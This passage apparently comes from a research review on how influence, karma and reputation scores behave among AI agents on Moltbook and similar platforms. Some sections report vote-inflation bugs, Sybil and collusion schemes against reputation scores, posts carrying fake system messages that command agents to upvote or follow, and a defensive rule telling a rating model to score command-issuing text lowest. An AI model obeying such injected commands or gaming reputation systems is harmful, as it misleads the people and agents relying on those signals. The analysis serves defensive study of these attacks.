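Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that agents on Moltbook become influential by being useful. They point to eudaemon_0, whose profile says that it helps agents connect securely, and MoltReg, which offers a simpler way to use the site. Other prominent profiles make this less convincing. The profile of SelfOrigin, third by in-degree, reads only "Updated description", and that of Jelly, twelfth, reads "type shi bro". The researchers would also need to check whether agents with equally useful-sounding profiles had few commenters.

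### Whether prominent agents change what others do

These scores measure how prominent an agent's position in the network is, not whether the agent changes what others do. Engagement, however, can be associated with what agents get to see. Mukherjee and colleagues compared posts that several agents had acted on at nearly the same time with similar posts that had no such burst. The posts with coordinated activity drew about six times as much interaction in their first five days and had about 3.4 times the exposure in snapshots of the site's feeds.

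The first figure partly follows from the definition, since a post counted as coordinated only if several agents acted on it early. The exposure figure is more informative, but the bursts may have been drawn to posts that would have done well anyway. Mukherjee and colleagues describe both figures as associations and warn that engagement records alone aren't enough to measure impact.

Li, Li and Zhou tested more directly whether agents respond to each other. Their data cover 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's launch to 8 February. They used a language model to turn each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings. This let them measure how close an agent's posts were to any other post, and whether this changed over time.

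The event study compared each agent's posts before and after it commented on another post, using windows of 20 posts, for example. If the post it commented on had influenced the agent, its later posts should have been closer to that post than its earlier ones. Other events on the site could have the same effect, so the study repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. The average change was close to zero, and the results for real and random posts largely overlapped. Comparing the words and phrases agents used gave the same result.

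This doesn't show that prominent agents lack influence, because the study combined comments on posts by all agents. Most authors have few commenters, so an effect specific to eudaemon_0 could disappear in the average. Li, Li and Zhou could test this with their existing data if they grouped events by the in-degree of the post's author.

The average also makes one-off changes hard to detect. Suppose an agent comments on a post that recommends a piece of software, installs the software and mentions it in one of its next 20 posts. Even if that post's similarity to the recommendation were 0.5 higher than usual, the average over 20 posts would rise by only 0.025. The installation wouldn't appear in the data. The test also leaves out agents that read a post without commenting.

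Li, Li and Zhou used a shuffled-feedback test to see whether agents learn from votes. They divided each agent's history into windows of, for example, ten posts, and picked out the highest-scoring 30% and the lowest-scoring 30% of posts in each. If votes shaped what the agent wrote, its posts in the next window should have moved toward the high-scoring posts and away from the low-scoring ones.

They then shuffled the scores within each window and measured the movement again. The posts and their order stayed the same, so only the votes could explain any difference between the real and shuffled results. The two barely differed, and both were centred near zero. This is good evidence that most agents in the test weren't steadily adjusting their subjects to win votes.

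However, the test covers only very active agents, since an agent needs 20 posts to fill two windows. Only about one in 20 of the accounts that Sodano and colleagues collected had written that many. Each comparison also uses only three high-scoring and three low-scoring posts, so small effects are hard to detect. The test could also miss a few agents that adapted to votes among many that didn't, and those few would matter most to a researcher looking for agents that seek influence.

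In their last test, Li, Li and Zhou checked whether agents recognised any common leaders. They published 45 posts in the voice of a newcomer, asking for accounts to follow, posts to read or general advice about the community, with three versions of each question for each of five submolts. Fifteen posts received comments, and five of these had comments naming an account or a post. Only one post received valid recommendations, and the agents who commented on it recommended different things.

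The lack of agreement fits their finding that the top PageRank positions changed hands from day to day. But the silence is harder to interpret, because 81% of all posts in their data had comments, compared with 33% of the test posts. The test posts may have been less visible than usual, for example because they came from a little-known account, so some agents may not have answered because they never saw the questions. An agent could also be influenced by accounts that it wouldn't name when asked.

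Li, Li and Zhou didn't run the tests on a human forum, so their results can't show that agents are harder to influence than people. A Reddit user's next 20 posts may not move much toward a post they commented on either. The paper nevertheless describes the results as a stark divergence from human social dynamics.

### When shared tastes look like influence

Even if Li, Li and Zhou had found that agents became more like the authors they commented on, influence might not have been the cause. Shalizi and Thomas state the problem in the title of their 2011 paper, *Homophily and contagion are generically confounded in observational social network studies*, which Price and colleagues cite. Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to form ties, and contagion is the spread of behaviour from one to another. Both can lead connected agents to behave alike, so records of connections and behaviour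 often can't show which one caused the similarity.

For example, suppose 50 of 100 agents have instructions to write about cryptocurrency, and the other 50 write about philosophy. Agent A posts about a new token, and 40 of the cryptocurrency agents comment. The next day, 80% of the cryptocurrency agents and 10% of the philosophy agents write about the token because they have seen it in the news. That includes 32 of A's 40 commenters (80%) and 13 of the other 60 agents (22%). A's post seems to have nearly quadrupled the chance that an agent writes about the token, even though it had no effect.

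A researcher who knew the agents' instructions could compare the cryptocurrency agents with each other and find no difference between those that commented and those that didn't. Outsiders don't know the instructions given to Moltbook's agents. An agent's past posts are a partial substitute, but two agents with similar posts may still respond differently to the same news.

The event study partly avoids this problem because it compares each agent with itself before and after the comment. This cancels out a constant interest in cryptocurrency, but not a change of interest. If operators told several agents to start covering a new token, those agents might comment on each other's posts and grow more alike without influencing each other. The random posts from the same day correct for subjects that the whole site takes up, but not for subjects that only cryptocurrency agents take up.

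Shared tastes can also hide influence. Agents probably comment most on subjects they already write about, which leaves less room for their later posts to move closer to the one they commented on. They may also comment when their interest in a subject is at its peak and then move on, so their later posts would drift away from that post. The near-zero average could therefore mean that nothing happened, or that this drift cancelled out a real influence of about the same size.

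An experiment can separate these explanations by randomly choosing which agents see a post. If one group of cryptocurrency agents sees A's post and another doesn't, the two groups should have similar interests and read the same news, so a later difference between them would be due to the post. To test whether A's prominence matters, researchers could show a third group the same text under the name of an unknown account. They could run this experiment in a laboratory network.

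## Reputation scores and how they move

Many platforms also score agents directly, using the votes or ratings that other agents give them. These reputation scores differ in how they treat old votes and in whether every voter counts equally. Both choices affect how quickly a score responds when an agent's behaviour changes and how easily the agent's operator can inflate it.

### Running totals

The simplest reputation score adds up every vote an agent has ever received:

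K = total upvotes − total downvotes

Moltbook's karma is a reputation score that, according to *MoltNet* (2026), adds up approval across everything an agent has written. Researchers download karma from the site instead of calculating it, so they can check it only against the votes they can see.

A running total falls only when new downvotes outnumber new upvotes, which rarely happens on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues found that downvotes made up 0.31% of 13.5 million votes on posts. On Reddit the usual share is 10–20%, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). The same paper lists the ten Moltbook accounts that had written the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content. Those accounts had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so harmful posting had lost them almost no karma.

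### Averages that forget

The beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail introduced in 2002, estimates how likely the next interaction with an agent is to go well. It keeps two numbers, α for good ratings and β for bad ones. Both start at 1, and the score is α/(α + β). An agent with nine good ratings and one bad one scores 10/12, or 0.83. Each new rating also reduces the weight of the earlier ones.

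Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, adapted this system for Cairn, a service where agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. Cairn forgets with time, even if no new ratings arrive. After t days without a rating, it updates both numbers:

α ← 1 + (α − 1) × 2^(−t/3)

β ← 1 + (β − 1) × 2^(−t/3)

Old ratings therefore lose half their weight every three days. A new rating s between 0 and 1, with weight w, then adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β. Cairn also calculates how much confidence the evidence justifies, and pulls the score toward 0.5 when there is little of it:

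c = n/(n + 3), where n = α + β − 2

score = c × α/(α + β) + (1 − c) × 0.5

An unrated agent scores 0.5 with zero confidence. A single worst-possible rating lowers the score only to 0.458, so one hostile rater can't do much damage.

To compare the two methods, suppose an agent gets four upvotes a day for ten days, no votes for the next ten, and then two upvotes and two downvotes a day for the last ten.

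| End of day | Running total | α/(α + β) | Confidence | Cairn's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The running total stays at 40 even though votes on the agent have gone from unanimous approval to an even split. Cairn's score falls twice, first because the old votes fade and then because the new ones are mixed. The confidence of 0.85 shows that the final score of 0.50 rests on recent evidence, even though it looks like a newcomer's score.

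Forgetting lowered the agent's score by 0.30 between days 10 and 20, although the agent did nothing wrong. It also raises the score of an agent with a bad record. Forty straight downvotes over the first ten days would bring its score down to 0.12, and twenty days of silence would bring it back to 0.50.

Switching to a beta score wouldn't be enough to fix Moltbook's karma. Because only one in 320 votes is a downvote, almost every agent with plenty of recent votes would score close to 1. Researchers can instead track an agent's standing by recording its karma every day and using the changes. They need to record upvotes and downvotes separately, because the daily change in the example is zero both when nobody votes and when upvotes and downvotes cancel out.

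### Scores weighted by the rater's standing

EigenTrust gives more weight to ratings from agents that have good ratings themselves, much as PageRank does with ties. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed it in 2003 for file-sharing networks, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. Each agent first divides one unit of trust among the agents it has rated:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

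Here sᵢⱼ is the number of good ratings minus bad ratings that agent i has given agent j. The score of j then depends on the scores of its raters:

tⱼ = (1 − a) × Σᵢ cᵢⱼ tᵢ + a × pⱼ

The designers choose a few agents to trust in advance, and pⱼ is agent j's share of that advance trust. The constant a sets how much weight the advance trust gets. An agent that has rated nobody passes its trust to the pre-trusted agents.

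For example, suppose P is the only pre-trusted agent and a is 0.1. P has given A three good ratings and B one. A has given P and B one each, and B has given P two. A fake account, F, has given C 100 good ratings.

| Agent | Running total | EigenTrust score | EigenTrust score if A also rates C once |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0.454 | 0.434 |
| A | 3 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| B | 2 | 0.240 | 0.185 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0.088 |
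| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C has by far the highest running total, but its EigenTrust score is zero because nobody trusts F. One good rating from A would raise C's score more than 100 from F. Moltbook could calculate EigenTrust scores if it records who cast each vote, information that Price and colleagues couldn't see.

### How karma is distributed on Moltbook

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 108,490 agent profiles between 27 January and 9 March 2026. The median agent had 1 karma and the mean was 29. The top account had about 235,000, and the top five together had 551,000, roughly 17.5% of the karma in the sample.

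The paper gives two Gini coefficients for karma, 0.966 in the main discussion and 0.935 in a figure and the summary, without explaining the difference. The coefficients for upvotes per agent (0.901 and 0.931) and upvotes per post (0.776 and 0.779) also differ between these passages. The two sets probably come from separate calculations, perhaps on different selections of accounts.

The two karma figures could differ because one leaves out accounts with no karma. If those accounts made up about 48% of the sample, leaving them out would lower the Gini coefficient from 0.966 to 0.935. But a single rule about zeros can't explain both pairs, because leaving out agents with no upvotes would lower the upvote coefficient too, and the passages that give the lower karma figure give the higher upvote figure. Either karma figure means extreme inequality, so the discrepancy matters mainly to anyone who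 wants to compare Moltbook with another platform or track the coefficient over time.

The top account had written only four posts. The most upvoted post in the crawl had 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned at most 31,432 karma. Comments are unlikely to have earned the other 200,000, since 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the top accounts received their karma from outside the normal voting process. Another possibility is that the votes were once visible and later disappeared.

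### Faults in the vote counts

Price and colleagues' crawl, which ended on 8 February, supports this second possibility. One post in it had 886,840 upvotes, and the crawl's average of 441 upvotes per author implies about 4.5 million upvotes on 20,040 posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawl covers the same twelve days plus another month, but has only 3.2 million upvotes on 1.3 million posts. Moltbook may have corrected the counts or removed the posts, or the later crawl may have missed them. If Moltbook corrected the counts but not karma, the top accounts would have kept karma from votes that no longer exist. Researchers could test this by comparing each agent's karma with the votes on its posts in both crawls.

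The early counts may also have included repeat votes by the same agent. The AI Times' *Moltbook security vulnerabilities exposed* reported that several people, including the operator of the prominent account SelfOrigin, had found a race condition that let bots inflate their numbers. With this kind of bug, the server checks whether an agent has already voted before recording its vote, so an agent that sends many requests at once can get several past the check before the server records the first. The AI Times is a small site, so its account needs confirmation.

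SelfOrigin also wrote one of Moltbook's best-known posts, which announced that it would get many upvotes and apologised for tricking the agents that gave them. Spinner and Illingworth's *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook* recorded 26,729 upvotes, 124 downvotes and 1,955 comments on the post. If the account used the race condition, far fewer agents could have produced that upvote count, and the post would be weaker evidence that agents will upvote anything if told to.

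Another fault made upvote counts too low. The Decoder's *Moltbook the thriving social network for AI agents* reported that researchers found that an agent's new vote on a post cancelled its earlier upvote, and that some posts stayed at the top of the "hot" feed for more than 17 days. By default, agents check the site every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, so an agent that upvoted the same post at every visit would add no upvotes by the end of the day. This could contribute to a pattern that De Marzo and colleagues found, in which a post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. They tested and rejected four other explanations, including downvotes and the author's standing.

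Karma also depends on what Moltbook tells agents to do. Agents regularly download a checklist from the site and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that upvoting became an explicit step only around 1 March. The share of comments with at least one upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. With only four days of data after the change, these small shifts could be due to chance. But a larger change to the checklist could raise all agents' karma without any agent becoming more popular.

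### Do agents with more karma have more followers?

Zerhoudi and colleagues found essentially no correlation between karma and followers (r = 0.001). Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, found a moderate one (r = 0.43). Their sample was much smaller. They had planned to collect 10,000 posts, but interface limits left them with 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. Their reported density and average number of ties imply a network of about 380 agents.

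Outliers are the most likely explanation. Both studies appear to use Pearson's r, which a single extreme value can dominate. Suppose nine agents have 1 through 9 karma, and each has as many followers as karma. The correlation is 1. Adding a tenth agent with 1,000 karma and five followers reduces it to 0.008. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the top account has about 8,000 times the mean karma. If it and the next few accounts have ordinary follower counts, r would be close to zero whatever the other 108,000 agents looked like. A sample of 380 agents would probably include none of these top accounts.

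Two other findings fit this explanation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma and follower count were the two best predictors of whether a post got a response, and that they were almost equally good. That would be surprising if karma and follower count were unrelated among ordinary agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found almost no correlation between karma and activity (r = 0.050). Yet Chard and colleagues found a median karma of about 117 among 5,000 of the site's most active commenters, compared with 1 for all agents in the earlier crawl. Some of that gap may exist because agents in the later sample had longer to collect votes.

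Timing may also explain some of the difference between the two correlations. Until 25 February, Moltbook instructed agents to be very selective about whom they followed. Zerhoudi and colleagues finished their crawl less than two weeks after the instructions changed. Ting and colleagues published their paper in May, and if they collected their data that spring, agents would have had more time to follow the accounts they upvoted.

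The 0.43 value is a better guide to ordinary active agents, but it comes from a small sample that may not be typical. Zerhoudi and colleagues could settle much of the question by repeating their calculation with ranks instead of raw values. In the ten-agent example, the rank correlation is 0.85.

Even a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers leaves more than 80% of the variation in followers unexplained. Ting and colleagues still call karma a robust indicator of trust and suggest that agents prefer to follow accounts with a good record. A simpler explanation is that agents whose posts are seen often get more votes and more followers.

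To test whether karma reflects quality, Chard and colleagues had a language model rate three comments by each of their 5,000 agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with karma (r = 0.02). Outliers could hide a relationship here too, but they would not affect median karma, which was 117 for agents with low ratings and 116 for agents with high ones. A second model's ratings agreed well with the first's (r = 0.85). The test is not decisive, because the model rated comments, while most karma probably comes from votes on posts, and an agent could write excellent posts but careless comments.

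### How fake accounts raise a score

Running totals are the easiest scores to inflate because every fake account can upvote every post. The AI Times reported that Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, had an agent register 500,000 accounts in one run. One upvote from each account would have given an author more than twice the karma of the top account in March.

The number of fake Moltbook accounts can't be determined from their owners' X accounts, since one person can open several X accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the linked X accounts had only one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms, but 71.1% of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found an identical message for minting tokens 2,411 times under 136 agent names, which suggests that a few operators ran many of the agents. Those accounts were minting tokens, but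 their operators could also have used them to vote for each other.

Averaging ratings limits the influence of fake accounts only while honest raters outnumber them. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that always gave wrong answers and rated every other agent 0. The system almost never misclassified an honest agent as bad while these attackers were a clear minority. As they approached half of all raters, it classified nearly every honest agent as bad. Groups that rated their own members 1 and everyone else 0 also escaped detection once they formed a majority. An honest majority is hard to guarantee on a site where one person can register half a million accounts.

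EigenTrust ignored F's 100 ratings in the earlier example only because no trusted agent had rated C. Once A has given C one real good rating, C can rate the fake account F in return. The trust that C receives then circulates between the two accounts and leaves only slowly. C's score rises from 0.088 to 0.258, the highest in the network, above even the score of P, the agent trusted in advance.

### Which scores can resist fake accounts

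A Sybil attack is the use of many fake identities. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric reputation score can withstand one, apart from trivial ones that, for example, give everyone the same value. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on which agent is which. Running totals and ordinary PageRank are symmetric.

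In the proof, an attacker copies the whole network by creating a fake version of every other agent and having the fakes rate each other as the real agents do. The attacker's own account belongs to both networks. The fake version of the top agent has the same pattern of ratings around it as the real one, so a symmetric score must rate them equally, and the attacker owns an account that ties for first place. Copying every agent that had posted or commented on Moltbook by October would take about 185,000 accounts, fewer than Nagli reportedly registered in one run, and most attacks would need far fewer.

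Cheng and Friedman also found scores that resist fakes. These scores start from an agent the user already trusts and follow ratings outward. In one version, a chain of ratings is as strong as its weakest link, and an agent's score is the strength of the best chain that reaches it. In the earlier example, P has given A three good ratings and A has given C one, so C's score from P's point of view is 1. Every chain to F passes through C, so F can't score higher than C, and no number of fakes can raise C's score. C also can't use fakes to overtake a higher-scoring agent, because that agent's best chain can't pass through C. If it did, the agent would score no higher than C.

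EigenTrust also starts from trusted agents, but it adds up all the trust that flows in, including trust that has already passed through the same account, which is why the loop between C and F works.

The best-chain score has drawbacks. A newcomer that nobody has rated scores zero, and two users who trust different agents may see different scores. It also can't protect against attackers who trick real agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook posts containing fake system messages or direct commands meant to make other agents upvote, follow or repost. If such a post made A give C two more good ratings, C's score would rise from 1 to 3 without any fake accounts.

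### Reputation services for agents

ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, separates the record of ratings from the calculation of a score. It describes one registry for agents' identities, another for feedback from their clients, and a third for independent checks of their work. Anyone can read the feedback and decide whose ratings to count. An application could follow Cheng and Friedman's result and count only ratings from clients it trusts. One that averaged all the feedback would be open to fake accounts, which ERC-8004 acknowledges can inflate an agent's reputation.

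Cairn calculates the score itself. An agent can look up a tool before using it and afterwards submit a rating with a written reason. Chard and colleagues also built an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that has a small language model rate each tool call automatically. Because a web page could contain text meant to manipulate that model, they instruct it to give the lowest rating to anything that tries to issue commands.

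When the paper was written, Cairn held only 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources, or about four each, not counting the Moltbook ratings. Cairn doesn't recommend anything with a confidence below 0.3. A tool that had just received four full-weight ratings would fall below that threshold after about five days without another. At this level of use, many tools would regularly look almost the same as unrated ones.

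How agents use the scores also affects how the scores move. In Chard and colleagues' simulation, agents that chose partners at random identified the persistent liars with an F1 score of 1.00 (F1 combines missed liars and false alarms into one number from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect). When agents picked partners in proportion to their scores, F1 was 0.94. When they refused to deal with any agent scoring below 0.5, F1 fell to 0.07, because the liars no longer received the bad ratings needed to identify them.

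Warnings are also harder to find than recommendations. Chard and colleagues searched Cairn with descriptions of tasks that agents had carried out, and checked whether the tool used for each task appeared in the top five results. Tools with mostly bad ratings appeared in only 34% of these searches, compared with 72% for most tools. Complaints tended to resemble the task description less than success stories did, so an agent that searches by task may never see the reviews that would have warned it against a tool.

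## Growth, influence share and turnover at the top

Centrality and reputation scores describe an agent at one moment. To find out whether an agent is gaining prominence, a researcher has to record its score at regular intervals. Doing this for every agent shows whether a few hold a growing share of the platform's attention, and whether those few change from month to month.

### One agent's growth

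A follower curve, F(t), plots an agent's follower count over time. The growth rate between two dates is

g = ln(F(t₂)/F(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)

At a constant rate, the count doubles every 0.69/g days. The table compares two agents over one week.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Followers at the start | 1,000 | 20 |
| Followers at the end | 1,050 | 40 |
| New followers | 50 | 20 |
| Growth rate per day | 0.7% | 9.9% |
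| Views of its posts | 10,000 | 500 |
| New followers per 1,000 views | 5 | 40 |

A added more followers, but B grew much faster and gained more followers per view, which is better evidence that readers like its posts. However, 20 followers is few enough that one operator with 20 accounts could have supplied them all.

The last row is the hardest to fill in. Moltbook publishes no record of who saw which post, so researchers need a substitute for views. They could use the 31 feed snapshots that Mukherjee and colleagues saved, but these are 10.5 hours apart on average and span only about 13 of the data set's 30 days. The snapshots contain 3,100 sightings of posts, so they cover at most 5.4% of the 57,465 posts, and most agents would have a recorded exposure of zero.

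A cruder substitute is the number of agents active on the site. In the peak week, when about 124,000 agents were active, an account that gained 100 followers gained 0.8 per 1,000 active agents. With 12,000 active, the same gain would be 8.3 per 1,000. Dividing by active agents corrects for audience size but not for an account's place in the feed.

Unlike new followers per week, which are a flow, a follower count is a stock that builds up over time and can stay high long after the audience has left. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of the 53,809 Moltbook agents that had passed a minimum level of activity stopped before the end of a 40-day window. The largest group of dropouts last appeared around 1 and 2 February. If an account's followers dropped out at the same rate, only about 73 of every 1,000 would still be active. The true number is probably higher, because any agent that did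 nothing in the final two days counted as a dropout. An agent that posts once a week would have had a five in seven chance of being counted as one.

Some follower curves can't fall. Chirper's agents can unfollow each other, but the weekly networks in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* include every follow made up to that week, so an agent's curve would stay flat even if it lost half its followers.

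Posts on Moltbook get nearly all their attention within a day. De Marzo and colleagues tracked 757,146 posts for at least three days and found that a post had received 99.4% of its three-day upvotes and 98.3% of its comments after 24 hours. An agent therefore has to keep posting to keep getting attention. Existing followers help somewhat, since posts by authors with more followers tended to get more upvotes (rank correlation 0.46). Part of that correlation may arise because popular posts bring their authors new followers.

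### Shares and the effective number of leaders

An agent's influence share is its part of the total:

sᵢ = xᵢ / Σⱼ xⱼ

Here xᵢ can be followers, comments received or any other score. The top-k share is the sum of the shares of the k highest-ranked agents. In the first five-agent example, where the in-degrees were 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the top-1 share is 4/6, or 67%.

The top-k share ignores how the leaders divide their part. If four agents hold 12.25% each, the top-4 share is 49%. If one agent holds 40% and three hold 3% each, it is also 49%, although the second platform has one dominant agent and the first has none. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, separates the two cases by squaring the shares before adding them:

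H = Σᵢ sᵢ²

The inverse of the index H, 1/H, is the effective number of leaders, the number of equally prominent agents that would give the same index. In the five-agent network, H is 4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36 = 0.5, so the followers are as concentrated as if two agents had split them equally. The two platforms with a top-4 share of 49% have effective numbers of about 17 and 6, respectively, assuming that thousands of small accounts hold the rest.

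### Turnover

A constant top-10 share could mean that ten agents have kept their positions for a year or that ten new ones replace them every week. The simplest way to tell is to compare successive top-k lists with the Jaccard index:

J = (agents on both lists) / (agents on either list)

If two top-ten lists share eight agents, 12 agents appear on at least one list, so J is 8/12, or 0.67. Identical lists score 1. J needs a baseline because two random lists of k agents, drawn from a platform of N agents, share k²/N agents on average. Two random top tens would share about 4.5 agents on average on a platform with 22 agents, and almost none on a platform with 10,000.

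Gaps in the data can also create turnover. *Assessing the Reliability of Longitudinal Bibliometric Rankings under Incomplete Citation Histories* (2026) ranks scientific publications under different assumptions about missing records. For a score based on accelerating citations, two of these assumptions gave the same top 10, but the top 20 overlapped at 0.74 and the top 50 at 0.56, with 14 of the 50 publications replaced. For a score based on plain growth, the top 10, 20 and 50 stayed the same even when the number of publications with a score rose from 196 to 490. Researchers who report turnover among agents should therefore check several top-k cutoffs and estimate how much turnover missing records could produce.

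Rank correlation compares the order of all agents on two dates. It is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Because most agents have few followers, the order of these agents mostly determines the correlation, which can stay high even if the whole top ten changes. It can also only include agents present on both dates, a serious restriction for daily networks on Moltbook, where the number of agents fell from 23,262 on 4 February to 12,373 the next day.

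Measured turnover also depends on how long the researcher watches. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a simulated town of language-model agents in which the rank correlation between starting wealth and later wealth was 0.964 after two weeks, 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26 weeks. The last figure comes from a single run, but the direction is clear. A study that ended after two weeks would have missed the considerable movement that had occurred by six months.

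Rankings by stocks, such as total followers, also change more slowly than rankings by flows, such as weekly gains. Suppose one agent has 1,000 followers and gains no more, while a newcomer starts from zero and gains 50 a week. The newcomer leads in weekly gains from the first week but needs more than 20 weeks to lead in total followers. Both rankings are correct, but only the weekly one shows who is attracting new followers now.

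### Empty accounts and growing networks

Two changes can move these measures a great deal without any agent becoming more or less prominent. One is the arrival of empty accounts, as in the earlier five-agent example. If n agents have a Gini coefficient of G and m accounts without a single follower join them, the new coefficient is

G′ = 1 − (1 − G) × n/(n + m)

The formula follows from the definition of the Gini coefficient. Each empty account adds to the total difference in follower counts, because it differs from each existing agent by that agent's whole count. It also lowers the mean, because the same followers are spread over more accounts. If 9,000 empty accounts join 1,000 agents with a Gini of 0.5, G′ is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

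On Moltbook, 184,909 of the 2.92 million registered agents had ever posted or commented. Even if those 184,909 had each received the same number of comments, the Gini coefficient over all registered agents would be 0.94.

Growth can also lower the top agents' share of attention. If N agents split attention equally, the top k hold k/N of it, which falls as N rises. The same happens with unequal shares. If a platform of 1,000 agents grows into ten separate communities, each an exact copy of the original, no agent loses a follower, but the original top ten agents hold a tenth of their former share.

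The table shows both changes in one example. The example starts with 1,000 agents, of which 100 split 60% of the followers equally and the other 900 split the remaining 40% equally.

| Measure | 1,000 agents | With 9,000 empty accounts | Ten copies of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Top-10 share | 6% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Share of the top 1% | 6% | 60% | 6% |
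| Effective number of leaders | 265 | 265 | 2,647 |

Every measure in the table changes in one of the two cases. Copying does not affect the Gini coefficient or the share of the top 1%, but adding empty accounts does, partly because the top 1% grows from ten agents to 100. The top-10 share and the effective number change with copying but not with empty accounts. Researchers can guard against both problems by counting only agents that were active in the period and comparing the top-k share with k/N, the share those agents would hold if influence were spread equally. In the example, the top ten hold six times their equal share both before and after the copying.

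A further weakness of PageRank shares is that the formula's random jumps give a little of the total even to accounts with no ties. If each of the 1,000 original agents follows someone, the 9,000 empty accounts would hold 57% of all PageRank, and every original agent's share would fall by more than half.

### When shares fall in a small arena

*Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) measures concentration on AITRAP, a platform where 22 agents earn credits by adding reasoning steps to a shared graph. Lei Zhenbing, the first author, created the platform. The top four agents' share of the activity score fell from 97.2% on 19 October 2026 to 49.4% on 25 October. The Gini coefficient barely changed over the three snapshots from 22 to 25 October, going from 0.582 to 0.577.

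These results are consistent, but they look contradictory because the paper has no Gini coefficient for 19 October. When the top k of N agents hold a share S, the Gini coefficient is at least S − k/N, which gives a minimum of 0.972 − 4/22 = 0.79 for that date. So both measures fell between 19 and 22 October and were flat afterwards. The top ten still held more than 92%, so the agents ranked fifth to tenth had about 43%, whereas all 18 agents outside the top four had shared 2.8% before. The leading group grew from four to ten, and the other 12 agents still had very little.

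The platform changed its tax on credits on 19 October, and two days later it changed both the rewards and the way agents chose their actions. Lei and Lei say that they can't separate the effects of these changes. They define the activity score as cumulative. If the leaders' scores never went down, the other 18 agents would have had to multiply theirs about 35-fold in three days to bring the top-4 share down to 50%. That is possible on a very young platform, but the platform may also have recalculated old scores because of the new tax rules.

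Merging accounts that appeared to have the same owner raised the top-4 share from 49.4% to 56.7% and the Gini coefficient from 0.577 to 0.625. On a platform with so few agents, the choice of which accounts to merge affects these measures more than three days of change does.

Lei and Lei tested for a trend with the Mann–Kendall test, which checks whether the later value is higher or lower for every pair of dates. The number of recorded events per reasoning step fell between every pair of their ten snapshots, giving a p-value of 0.00008. The fall was only 4%, but the test measures how consistent a change is, not how large. The p-value also overstates the evidence because the snapshots aren't independent observations. At least five of the ten come from 25 October, and each contains nearly all the data in the one before. The same problem affects any trend test on cumulative follower counts.

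Human platforms offer some idea of what is normal. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) found that the Gini coefficient of interactions stayed very stable within each data set, although it rose significantly in several. The study used the logarithms of interaction counts to reduce the weight of extreme values. This makes platforms easier to compare, but it also hides changes at the top. If an account falls from 10,000 interactions to 5,000, its logarithm falls by only about 8%.

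### Moltbook's first leaders

Li, Li and Zhou provide the main evidence on turnover at the top of Moltbook. They built a separate network for each day from 28 January to 8 February, except 1 February, with a tie from each agent to every agent whose post or comment it responded to. They then calculated the combined PageRank shares of the top one, three, five and ten agents. These shares dropped sharply after the first few days and stayed low in both the daily and cumulative networks. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that influence spread out as the site grew.

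A fall in the top ten agents' share of PageRank over the first days is not enough to show that influence spread out, because the network was growing so quickly. It had 19 agents on 28 January and 23,262 on 4 February, so an equal split would have given the top ten 53% of all PageRank on the first date and 0.04% on the second. If the top ten had held 60% on the first date and 5% on the second, for example, their share would have fallen twelvefold, but it would have risen from 1.1 times an equal share to 116 times.

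The later days are better evidence. From 4 to 8 February, the daily network shrank by almost two-thirds, to 8,420 agents. If influence had been split equally among agents, the smaller network would have nearly tripled the top ten's share, yet the measured shares remained low. If anything, the leaders' advantage over an average agent narrowed.

Over the whole period, the ten agents that received the most comments and replies got 32,960 of them, or 1.9% of the 1.75 million in the daily networks. That is about 73 times the 0.026% that ten agents would have received if responses had been split equally among the 38,830 agents that had posted.

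Li, Li and Zhou also looked for supernodes, agents far more influential than the rest. They ranked each day's agents by PageRank and calculated the gap between each agent and the next:

Δᵢ = PRᵢ − PRᵢ₊₁

Every agent above the largest gap counted as a supernode. Some gap is always the largest, so the rule produces at least one supernode on any day, even when no agent stands out. If the top scores were 0.0100, 0.0099, 0.0097 and 0.0096 and every later gap was smaller, the first two agents would be supernodes because the second led the third by 2%. A chart caption calls the supernodes statistically significant, but the paper describes no significance test.

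The rule identified fewer than ten supernodes every day, which Li, Li and Zhou take as a sign that no growing core of leaders formed. But in a heavy-tailed network the widest gaps are usually at the top, because the leaders are far apart and the thousands of agents below them are close together, so the rule would probably return a small number whether or not a core was forming.

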